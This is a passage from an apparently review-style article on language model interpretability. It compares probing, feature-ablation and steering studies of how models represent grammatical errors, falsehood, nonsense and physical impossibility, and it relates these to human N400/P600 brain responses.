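If a model only represented whether something was wrong with a sentence, it would represent nonsensical sentences in much the same way whether or not they were grammatical. Li and Kim tested this with SCaMP, a collection of grammar datasets with plausible and implausible versions. In the implausible version, every sentence combines a verb with the wrong sort of noun. An invented example is the grammatical sentence "The teacher drank the staircase", paired with the ungrammatical "The teacher drank staircase the".

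Grammar probes fitted on plausible sentences were on average only 1.06 points less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and the largest drop in any model was 4.34 points. Probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset also succeeded on its implausible version 90.2% of the time.

This is good evidence against an all-or-nothing signal that something is wrong, but weaker evidence against a shared axis on which faults add up. In the Denver example, the shared axis gave "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" a score of −2 and "The city of Denver are in Vietnam" a score of −6. A probe with its threshold at zero would classify both as ungrammatical. After subtracting their average, −4, the scores become 2 and −2, and the probe classifies both correctly. Li and Kim subtracted averages before probing, but their description leaves open whether they did so separately for the implausible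 sentences. If they did, they would have removed any constant effect of implausibility, and a probe using a shared axis could have passed the test.

Nonsensical sentences are also a poor substitute for false ones. The claim that Denver is in Vietnam is false but makes sense, whereas it is hard to say what drinking a staircase would mean. A model could represent ungrammatical sentences differently from nonsensical ones but similarly to false ones.

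### Subtracting the shared part

The other test removes from the grammar vector whatever it has in common with another vector. If θ is the grammar vector and φ is the difference vector for another contrast, the new vector is

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / φ · φ) φ.

The fraction measures how far θ extends along φ, as a multiple of φ's length. Subtracting that multiple of φ from θ leaves a vector perpendicular to φ, so moving a sentence's activation along φ no longer changes the sentence's score. If the grammar probe was measuring only general acceptability, it should now fail.

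The Denver example, where the truth vector φ is (2, 0), shows what the test can detect. If the axes overlap, the grammar vector θ is (1.2, 1.6), so θ · φ is 2.4 and φ · φ is 4. The fraction (θ · φ) / (φ · φ) is then 0.6, and subtracting 0.6φ from θ leaves (0, 1.6).

| | Shared axis | Separate axes | Overlapping axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar vector θ | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| After subtraction, θ′ | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.6) |
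| Score of both grammatical sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of both ungrammatical sentences | 0 | −4 | −2.56 |

When the axis is shared, nothing remains, and the probe gives every sentence the same score. In the other two cases, the probe still separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences perfectly.

Li and Kim first used the average of all 26 difference vectors as φ. Averaging might dilute a signal found in only a few datasets, so they also tried the single vector whose direction was closest to θ. Neither subtraction changed the probes' accuracy or success rate much, except in some of the smaller models. As a control, they subtracted the average of 26 vectors from other grammar datasets. This reduced the probes to chance performance, which shows that the method can make a probe fail when two vectors share what the probe relies on.

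The test therefore rules out the shared axis for most of these models. It can't distinguish separate axes from overlapping ones, because both pass it. In the table, a cosine of 0.6 between the grammar and truth vectors doesn't reduce the probe's performance once the shared part is removed. But the original probe, which still contains the shared part, would give true sentences higher scores than false ones. So Li and Kim's result is compatible with Cho and colleagues' finding that moral content shifts sentences along a grammar vector.

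### A search for violation detectors

A separate grammar signal suggests a model might have internal components that respond to errors and make ungrammatical sentences less probable. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for such components and found almost none.

Hardy and Padó used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. They examined four layers in each of six models from the GPT-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with nine billion parameters, using autoencoders that other researchers had already trained.

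For every feature they computed a sensitivity score, which is its average activation on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences minus its average on the grammatical ones. They took the highest-scoring features (15 in GPT-2) as candidate detectors, set them to zero, and measured how the log probability of each sentence changed. They compared this with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen features. A set of detectors had to meet three criteria at the same layer:

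- **Effect:** removing the features makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, by more than removing random ones does.
- **Stability:** grammatical sentences hardly change. Their average log probability moves by less than 0.05, and no differently than when random features are removed.
- **Preference:** removal favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, and does so more than random removal.

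The table shows how many of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar met each criterion in at least one layer, counting only results that passed the statistical tests. (Hardy and Padó divide the benchmark slightly more finely than the twelve areas its creators describe.)

| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
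| Stability | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 78 combinations of model and area of grammar met all three criteria. Hardy and Padó also found no feature shared by every area.

Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 is a typical case in which the candidate features were not specific to errors. Removing them raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The features therefore seem to affect the probability of sentences in general, with only a slightly larger effect on ungrammatical ones. Removing only the most sensitive feature did not make the effect specific to errors either.

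Hardy and Padó describe the preference criterion as a larger effect on ungrammatical sentences, but their formula is stricter. It requires the ungrammatical sentence to have a higher log probability than the grammatical one, on average, after the features are removed. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("that chair", "those chairs"), removing the features in GPT-2 raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.05. This case still failed the criterion because the log probability of the ungrammatical sentences remained 0.52 lower. A feature that contributes part of the penalty for an error would fail in the same way.

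The opposite happened with words like "ever". The ungrammatical sentences were more probable by an average of 3.8 even when random features were removed, so this part of the criterion was met from the start.

A fairer preference criterion would therefore change some of the counts, but it wouldn't reverse the overall result, because only 12 of the 78 combinations met the stability criterion, which doesn't depend on that formula. Even determiner–noun agreement failed it, because the grammatical sentences changed significantly more than when random features were removed, though by less than 0.05.

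### How both results can hold

Li and Kim found a grammar signal that works across many kinds of error, while Hardy and Padó found hardly any dedicated detectors. These results are compatible because a readable signal doesn't have to come from a few specialized features.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 features each respond slightly to bad grammar, with averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If the features vary independently, each one alone has an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The best 15 together reach 0.61, but a probe that adds up all 1,000 reaches 0.99, and setting 15 of them to zero would leave it at 0.99. Real models probably fall somewhere between this case and one with a few dedicated grammar detectors, since Wang and colleagues could read grammar quite well from about ten selected neurons.

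Hardy and Padó suggest a similar explanation, but with the signal spread over several layers. They also suggest that their sensitivity score may have missed the right features, or that the autoencoders may have absorbed the signal into features with other meanings. Their negative result therefore applies only to features that this method can find.

The studies also measured different things. Hardy and Padó looked for features that made ungrammatical sentences improbable. Li and Kim read a signal from the last-layer activation at the closing full stop, which can only affect what comes next. The model has already assigned a probability to every word in the sentence by then, so this signal can't be what made the ungrammatical sentence improbable. Li and Kim also found a grammar signal at the word where the error appears, which could affect the rest of the sentence, but they did not intervene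 on it.

There is a similar gap between the grammatical structure that probes can read from a model and how the model behaves. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used probes to recover the grammatical structure of BLiMP's correct sentences, such as which words depend on which. The probes' accuracy did not predict how well a model chose the grammatical sentence in a pair.

Other interventions have found components that do affect grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) identified the units in seven models that respond most to each of BLiMP's 67 constructions. These units causally supported the models' performance on grammar, and the sets for different types of agreement overlapped.

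*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Strengthening three heads in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model improved or maintained its accuracy on questions and relative clauses, where a word such as "what" fills a gap later in the sentence. Strengthening them also helped with subject-verb agreement when another phrase came between the two.

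These components help a model determine which form is correct. A model could do this without a dedicated component for detecting that a sentence contains an error. It would give the correct form a high probability, which leaves less for the others.

### The missing combination

None of these experiments used sentences that are both ungrammatical and false. Almost all the sentences in Li and Kim's truth datasets are grammatical, and their grammar datasets have no truth labels. Researchers can use these datasets to test whether a grammar vector classifies well-formed statements as true or false, but not whether a truth probe still works on ungrammatical sentences such as "The city of Denver are in the United States".

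Research on human reading already uses a similar design. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024), which models the brain's responses to unexpected words, uses sentences in which victims reported a robbery "to police" (correct), "police" (ungrammatical), "to markets" (nonsensical) or "markets" (both ungrammatical and nonsensical). Replacing nonsense with falsehood would give the same four conditions as the Denver sentences. Using many facts and several kinds of error, researchers could fit one truth vector on the well-formed sentences and another on the ill-formed ones, then test each on the other set.

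The study also shows a difficulty with sentences that are both ungrammatical and false, because their truth depends on how the error is corrected. Its model handles an error by generating alternatives the writer may have meant, and for "reported the robbery markets" it produced "reported the robbery masterminds" instead of "reported the robbery to markets". A test would therefore need errors that nearly everyone would correct in the same way, such as "The city of Denver are", which often rules out sentences with their words shuffled.

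Another gap is that Li and Kim used only the last layer and did not search for the best one. Grammar and meaning may become readable at different depths. *Decoding Probing* found that the first third of GPT-2's layers already captured whether a sentence was grammatical. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) studied a different model, phi-2, and found that a linear classifier struggled to tell plausible sentence endings from implausible ones in the lowest third of the model's layers.

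Truth may be easiest to read from a layer between the first and the last. Ravfogel and colleagues could separate true from false statements of one type with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B, but the separation was best at layer 11 of 32. Truth can therefore still be read from the last layer, at least in a model of that size. But grammar and truth could share a direction in the middle layers that is no longer detectable in the last one.

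The models in these studies are also small and, in Li and Kim's case, not trained for conversation. People want truth detectors for chat models, and the leading chat models are far larger. Developers train chat models further on human judgements of their answers. Because people tend to prefer answers that are both correct and well written, this training might bring the two properties closer together inside the model. But in Li and Kim's study, larger models had more general grammar probes, and subtracting other contrasts degraded the grammar signal most in small models. This suggests that larger models separate the two properties more cleanly, though nobody has tested this on the largest models.

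### Why truth becomes linear, and whether grammar could

If the grammar signal at the end of a sentence can only affect what follows, why would a model compute it? Ravfogel and colleagues explained the truth signal by saying that false statements cluster in the training text.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. This is only indirect evidence, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. For example, if an article correctly reports that a strike did not take place, the strike is labelled false even though the report is true.

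Their toy model shows how much a language model could gain. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of one country and the capital of another. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. With many possible answers, the average saving is

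H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This saving is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer network trained with ρ = 0.99 to develop a linear truth signal. The network memorized the facts within 1,000 batches, and the signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The signal comes from comparing the answer the model has memorized with the answer in the text. The network adds a vector computed from the subject to one computed from the stated answer. The two vectors largely cancel when the stated answer is right and leave a remainder when it is wrong. The remainder points in a different direction for each fact, so a single linear probe can't detect it until the next step, normalization, rescales every activation to the same length.

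A simplified version with two numbers shows why. Suppose a true statement gives (3, 0), while two false ones give (3, 4) and (3, −4). The true point lies exactly halfway between the false ones, so no straight line can separate it from both. Dividing each point by its length gives (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The first number is now 1 for the true statement and 0.6 for both false ones, so a threshold of 0.8 on that number separates them. The same rescaling makes the network more confident about the next fact after a true statement than after a false one.

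Real models show some of the predicted behaviour. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth vector to its activations tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, knowledge of facts rose quickly at first and the truth signal grew more slowly, although the two phases overlapped. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization created the signal in that model. The idea that false statements cluster therefore has more support than the proposed mechanism.

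The account extends to grammar only if ungrammatical sentences also cluster in certain kinds of text, which they probably do. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020) reports that errors are much more common in the essays used in earlier research than on ordinary websites. If so, an ungrammatical sentence is a clue to what kind of text the model is processing. Li and Kim note that nobody has measured this clustering in the models' own training data.

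Models behave as if errors predict more errors. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) placed up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before BLiMP's minimal pairs. When those sentences contained the same kind of error as the pair, the accuracy of a model with 6.7 billion parameters fell by more than 70 points, so it usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Other kinds of errors lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and unrelated Wikipedia text had almost no effect. Most of the larger drop therefore depends on the errors being of the same kind, and the model may just be imitating them. The smaller drop from other kinds of errors is better evidence for a general signal that the text is ungrammatical.

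*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar effect in code, where a model was 7 to 200 times as likely to make a given type of error in its continuation if the existing code already contained one.

If grammar became linear in the way the toy model describes, it might well share an axis with truth, because the probe in that model measures the length of the remainder, not its direction. A mismatch between the expected "is" and the written "are" would also leave a remainder, and after normalization it would lower the same number that a wrong capital city does. Li and Kim's results are evidence against a shared axis in most of their models, which is consistent with the failure to find the mechanism in Pythia-6.9B.

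Even if ungrammatical and false sentences tend to occur together in training data, a model need not represent grammar and truth along a shared axis. Some texts have only one of the two faults, such as an accurate but careless forum post or a grammatical hoax. The more common these texts are, the more a model gains from tracking grammar and truth separately. The training data for Pythia and OLMo is public, so researchers could count how often the two faults occur together and check whether the angle between the grammar and truth vectors varies with that frequency.

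## Nonsensical sentences compared with impossible and improbable ones

A sentence can follow the rules of grammar and still make no sense. Such a sentence is hard to call false because it is unclear what would make it true. A model might represent nonsensical sentences the same way as ungrammatical ones, as extreme cases of improbable ones, or separately from both.

### From ice to yesterday

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases about everyday events and gave each one five endings.

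| Category | "Chilling a drink using…" | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | None |
| Improbable | snow | Unusual but possible |
| Impossible | fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | Makes no sense |
| Ungrammatical | onto | Wrong kind of word |

Chilling a drink with fire is physically impossible, but it could happen in a fantasy novel. Chilling a drink with yesterday makes no sense even in fiction, because yesterday isn't something anyone can use on a drink. Readers could make sense of the phrase by taking "Yesterday" as a brand of ice bucket, but that changes the word's meaning.

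"Yesterday" is a borderline case if ill-formed text is text that breaks a rule you can check without knowing the facts. A reader must know what the words mean to spot the fault, but doesn't need to know what has happened in the world. Hu, Sosa and Ullman leave open whether it is a grammatical error. They mention a comparison with type errors in programs, such as asking for the length of a number with `len(5)`.

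Researchers differ on whether to count some nonsensical sentences as ungrammatical. The grammar benchmark BLiMP includes pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture", while *How is BERT surprised?* treats the violations in these pairs as errors of meaning. When Hardy and Padó searched GPT-2 for features that detect violations, they got similar results for these pairs and for BLiMP's other areas. Removing the candidate features raised the log probability of the nonsensical sentences by 0.43, but also raised that of the normal ones by 0.22.

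People distinguish nonsense from impossibility fairly well. Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked 149 people to sort the four grammatical kinds of ending into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. They classified 83% of the inconceivable endings as nonsense and 63% of the impossible ones as impossible, where guessing would give 25%. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. So people don't seem to recognize nonsense just by judging it less likely than the impossible.

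### Is nonsense more surprising than bad grammar?

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a less probable word has a higher surprisal. Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured it for each ending in five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3-70B. In all five, average surprisal was lowest for "ice" endings, followed by "snow", "fire", "yesterday" and "onto" endings.

Word frequency can't explain this order. The nonsensical and ungrammatical endings are more common in ordinary text than the others, which should make them less surprising. A model that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens also did not reproduce most of the order. In that model, ungrammatical endings were slightly more surprising than nonsensical ones, but the other neighbouring categories were not separated.

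Leivada and colleagues found the opposite order for nonsense and bad grammar. Across their 50 sentences, meaningless endings such as "a glass of cold laptops" had higher average surprisal in all eight models than endings with reversed word order, such as "a glass of water cold". The average gap ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

The two studies used very different grammatical errors. "Water cold" contains the same words as "cold water", and both words fit the topic. "Water" is even a normal continuation of "a glass of", so the model should not assign an unusually low probability to any word before "cold". In "cold laptops", nothing in the sentence leads a reader to expect "laptops". The invented numbers below, given in bits, show how this difference could produce Leivada and colleagues' result. Each extra bit halves the probability.

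| Ending of "a glass of…" | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold water | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| water cold | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| cold laptops | 3 | 18 | 21 |

The ungrammatical ending "onto" is more disruptive than a reversal such as "water cold", because readers can tell what the reversal means but not what "chilling a drink using onto" means. On the account of string probability by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, the reversal keeps the message and adds only the penalty for one error, whereas it is hard to find a message that the "onto" phrase expresses with only one error.

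The scoring also differed. Leivada and colleagues added up surprisal over the whole sentence, whereas Hu, Sosa and Ullman averaged it over the tokens of the ending. Averaging can lower the score of a nonsensical ending that begins with an unsurprising "a". Suppose that in the ending of "baking a cake inside a sigh", "a" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "sigh" has 18, while the ungrammatical ending "grasp" has 15. The average for "a sigh" is then 10 bits, which is lower than for "grasp", but the total is 20, which is higher. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because "yesterday" has no article.

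So neither order shows that models are generally more sensitive to grammar than to meaning, or the reverse. A fairer comparison would add a reversed ending to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's phrases ("chilling a drink ice using") and score every ending with both methods.

Leivada and colleagues' main objection is that a high surprisal can't be used to tell which kind of fault a sentence has, and this doesn't depend on the order. Hu, Sosa and Ullman's averages are compatible with the objection, since categories with different averages can still overlap. Researchers have to examine activations to find out whether models represent the categories separately.

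### A vector for each pair of categories

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, did this with the four categories of grammatical sentences from *Shades of Zero*. They built a difference vector for each of the six pairs of categories from the activation at each sentence's final full stop. For example, the vector for probable and impossible sentences is the average difference in activation between matched sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling it with fire.

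They chose the layer separately for each pair of categories, by repeatedly building the vector from four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. To classify a new pair of sentences, they scored both with the vector and labelled the higher-scoring one as probable. Comparing two sentences needs no threshold, so it is easier than classifying a single sentence.

The researchers tested the vectors on three other datasets, which contain different kinds of impossibility and nonsense. The original impossible sentences break laws of physics, whereas one of the new datasets includes biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings. The original nonsense uses abstract nouns where the verb needs a physical thing. The new nonsense has objects doing what only living things can do, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". (Leivada and colleagues describe the same sentence as impossible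 rather than nonsensical, so this boundary is also disputed.)

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters (the largest had 13 billion), the vectors on average matched or beat string probability on every pair of categories, sometimes by a large margin. Part of this advantage may come from the labelled examples used to build the vectors, since string probability uses none. But Lepori and colleagues also tried the directions along which activations vary most, using the same labels to choose the best one, and these did worse than the difference vectors.

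Two of the test sets were designed to be misleading. In one, the nonsensical sentence has the same words as the sensible one in a different order, as in "The laptop bought the teacher" and "The teacher bought the laptop". In the other, the word that makes a sentence nonsensical suits the topic, while the word that replaces it in the sensible version doesn't. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsensical, but replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes it sensible. String probability worked well on the reordered sentences but was systematically wrong on the second set. The difference vectors classified both kinds reliably, so they don't just measure how closely the words are related.

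The six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave mixed results, and string probability beat the vectors at separating probable from nonsensical sentences. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction that covers both nonsense with abstract nouns and nonsense where objects act like people.

The vectors also reflect human disagreement. Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's positions along three of the vectors to predict how many people would call the event possible. They made similar predictions from string probability. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B.

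| "Someone is about to…" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

String probability barely distinguishes staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. The vectors place the disputed case, staying awake for five days, between the two.

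### Whether the nonsense vector is a grammar vector

Lepori and colleagues left out the ungrammatical endings, such as "onto", that were in the original materials, so they did not measure how similar the vector for nonsense is to one for bad grammar. Their closest evidence comes from 2,000 varied sentences that people had rated for qualities such as grammaticality and how easy they are to picture.

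A sentence's position along the vector between impossible and nonsensical sentences correlated mainly with how easy the sentence is to picture and how much it brings physical objects or places to mind. Grammaticality did not stand out. This suggests that the difference between "yesterday" and "fire" inside these models is mostly not about grammar. It may partly reflect how abstract the words are, because the nonsensical endings used to build the vector are all abstract or non-physical.

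A sentence's position along the vector between improbable and impossible sentences correlated with ratings of its grammaticality, its likelihood and how much sense it makes. People probably rate garbled sentences low on all three, so the correlation with grammaticality may be indirect. Lepori and colleagues report only the size of each correlation, not its sign. Still, the correlation with grammaticality is a reason to test whether a vector for impossibility responds to bad grammar.

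Steering gives some evidence that the vectors affect what models write. The researchers added them to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". It wrote "video game" and "snake" when steered with the vector for impossible events, and "smile" and "team" with the vector for nonsense.

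Completions were generally least surprising to the unsteered model when they were generated without steering, and increasingly surprising with the improbable, impossible and nonsensical vectors, in that order. But the comparison lacks a control with random vectors of the same length. Steering strongly in any direction can disrupt a model, and a longer vector steers more strongly. Some completions generated with the nonsensical vector were ungrammatical, such as "Someone treated the wound using a The". This could mean that nonsense and bad grammar share part of a direction, or that the steering was too strong.

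### Nonsense comes first

Lepori and colleagues also measured when each distinction becomes readable. They found the same order in larger models compared with smaller ones, later in training compared with earlier, and in deeper layers compared with shallower ones:

1. nonsensical sentences against all the others
2. probable against impossible (ice and fire)
3. probable against improbable (ice and snow)
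4. improbable against impossible (snow and fire)

To study how these distinctions develop during training, they used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had earlier tracked surprisal in an older OLMo model over ten checkpoints, from 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Ungrammatical endings separated from the rest first, and improbable and impossible endings separated from each other last. Together, the two studies suggest that models learn to distinguish bad grammar first, then nonsense, and only later what is possible. But the evidence that bad grammar comes first is from surprisal alone, since nobody traced it in the activations for these phrases.

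A single scale of oddness could also produce this order, so the order doesn't prove that the model represents nonsense as a different kind of thing. Suppose the average probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical sentences are at 0, 3, 5 and 11 on such a scale. Nonsense is then at least 6 away from everything else, while probable and impossible are 5 apart, probable and improbable 3, and improbable and impossible 2. If larger gaps are easier to detect, the distinctions will appear in the order that Lepori and colleagues found.

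There is some evidence that the three vectors measure more than one scale. Leaving out any one of them worsened predictions of how people sorted the *Shades of Zero* phrases into all four categories. If all three measured the same quantity, two should have done almost as well. However, the vectors can come from different layers, so they could be noisy measurements of one quantity, and three of those would still predict better than two.

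### Evidence from layer to layer

If a model needs a sentence's structure to work out its meaning, grammatical errors should be detectable in earlier layers than nonsense. *How is BERT surprised?* gave early support for this in the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, where grammatical errors stood out five or six layers before errors of meaning.

The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary sentences through the model and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the activations at each layer, without training a classifier on errors. They then compared how far the activations for an anomalous sentence and its normal counterpart fell outside this curve. One set contrasted "The cats won't eat the food that Mary gives them" with an ungrammatical version ("won't eating") and a nonsensical one ("won't bake").

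Two results complicate this order. One set of nonsensical sentences, including "The pilot amazed the airplane", stood out in early layers, as grammatical errors did. In BERT and XLNet, two other models of the same generation, only grammatical errors stood out at any layer.

The method can also miss information that a model has, such as whether a sentence violates common sense. For pairs such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" and the same sentence with the normal word, "defendants", the distance measure picked the normal sentence 49% of the time, no better than guessing. But when RoBERTa filled in the missing word, it ranked the normal word higher 94% of the time. Without pushing activations far from their usual range, a fault can still change them in a way that a probe could read.

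Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou tested whether a classifier could detect nonsensical sentences from the layers of phi-2, a model with 32 layers and 2.7 billion parameters. Half of their 1,520 sentences ended sensibly ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and the other half ended nonsensically ("bakes sunlight"). The classifier beat chance only from layer 18 to layer 30 and performed best at layer 22, with an AUC of 0.723. They suggest this resembles human reading, in which people detect errors of meaning after working out the grammar.

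Their experiment can't show such an order, because it had no ungrammatical sentences. The signal for bad grammar might have appeared at the same layers or later.

The classifier was also very weak, because it used only the average of all the numbers in all the tokens' activations. A change that raises some numbers and lowers others by the same amount doesn't affect this average, even if an ordinary linear probe could detect it easily. Phi-2 also processes text from left to right, so every activation before the last word is identical in the two sentences of a pair, which dilutes the difference further. A stronger classifier could therefore detect nonsense well before layer 18.

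### Later tests of the order

In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) used stronger probes and compared form with meaning directly. They fitted logistic regression to the last token's activation at each layer of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They tested form with grammatical minimal pairs and meaning with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

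They recorded the first layer at which each probe reached 95% of its best score. This layer was generally later for meaning than for form in all six models. Chat training made almost no difference to what could be decoded with the probes, which is relevant because most of the other studies used base models.

The sentence about the cup is false or odd rather than nonsensical. He and colleagues' result therefore supports an order in which grammar comes before knowledge about things, but it doesn't show where nonsense belongs in that order. The two kinds of test also differ in difficulty. Agreement between a noun and its verb follows a general rule, whereas the knowledge test requires the model to know about whisks in particular.

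In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They used only normal sentences. To study form, they compared sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they compared sentences with their paraphrases.

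Sentences with the same structure had similar representations at every layer. Paraphrases had dissimilar representations in the early layers and were most similar in the middle layers. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, structure explained much of the activations very early in training, and meaning came to explain more of them later.

Acevedo and colleagues then tested whether they could remove information about a sentence's structure or its meaning without removing the other. They captured structure by averaging the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and meaning by averaging the activations of a sentence's translations into six languages. They removed each average's direction from the sentence's activation and tested what remained on two tasks.

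| Removed | Accuracy at identifying the structure | Correct paraphrase among the three closest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Structure | 10% | 90% |

On these tasks, structure and meaning can be separated cleanly. On a broader measure of similarity, however, removing meaning left the similarity between sentences with the same structure mostly unchanged, while removing structure made paraphrases noticeably less similar. The researchers suggest that structure carries some of the meaning, such as which noun is the subject.

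Later work therefore supports the general claim that structure is readable in earlier layers than meaning, and does so in newer and much larger models than RoBERTa. It doesn't confirm the narrower claim that models detect bad grammar before nonsense, because neither study tested nonsensical sentences. A direct test would use the same probe at every layer of a recent model to distinguish "ice" from "onto" and "ice" from "yesterday".

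### A comparison with human readers

Several of these researchers took the idea of separate stages from recordings of electrical activity in the brain. A word that doesn't fit the meaning of a sentence, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks", produces a larger N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word. As *Category Mistakes Electrified* explains, grammatical errors typically don't enlarge the N400 but often produce a P600, a positive wave at about 600 milliseconds.

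In these two waves, the brain responds to meaning before grammar. If layers corresponded to moments in time, models would therefore respond to meaning in earlier layers than grammar, but the layer studies found the opposite. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou instead cite weaker brain responses between 100 and 500 milliseconds that other researchers have linked to grammar. With several waves to choose from, researchers can easily find one that fits a model's layers.

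*How is BERT surprised?* also notes that later experiments found exceptions to the division between the waves, and that researchers no longer think a simple contrast between grammar and meaning can explain the N400. Its authors warn that the same could happen to their own result.

Language model surprisal predicts the N400 better than the P600. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) reports that surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a speech-processing model, predicted brain responses 300 to 600 milliseconds after a word but not those from 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. According to *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, surprisal still predicts too large or too small an N400 for some anomalies, including some errors in the forms of words.

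*Decomposition of surprisal* proposes splitting a word's surprisal into how surprising the word is under a shallow reading of the sentence, which may silently correct errors, and the surprisal that remains. The shallow part predicted the N400 and the remainder predicted the P600, while undivided surprisal had no significant effect on the P600. If this is right, ordinary surprisal combines two quantities that the brain handles at different times, which could explain why studies of surprisal disagree about whether nonsense or bad grammar is worse.

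Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested more directly whether layers correspond to stages of reading. They computed surprisal from inner layers by feeding each layer's activations straight into the model's final output step. Across 21 models, earlier layers best predicted how long readers first looked at a word, and later layers generally matched measures of slower responses, such as the N400.

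The results for the N400 varied, however. In one dataset, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers predicted the N400 best, but the last fifth did best on the same data when the researchers adjusted each layer's activations before the output step. The study also used mostly ordinary text, so it compares the timing of word prediction rather than error detection.

In *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014) recorded people's brain responses to words that made a sentence correct, nonsensical or factually false. Responses to nonsense differed from responses to correct sentences in an early wave at about 200 milliseconds. Responses to false sentences also differed by the time of the later N400 wave. Lepori and colleagues found a similar order in language models, where nonsense became distinguishable before impossibility, although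 an impossible event is not quite the same as a false statement.

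## Statements about invented things compared with false ones

"The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is a grammatical sentence about two places that don't exist. No fact about Staakess supports or contradicts it, so a language model has no basis for classifying it as true, or as false in the way that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. A model with a single state for everything that isn't true should represent the two statements alike. If it represents them differently, it has more than one state for things that aren't true, and ungrammatical sentences might have their own.

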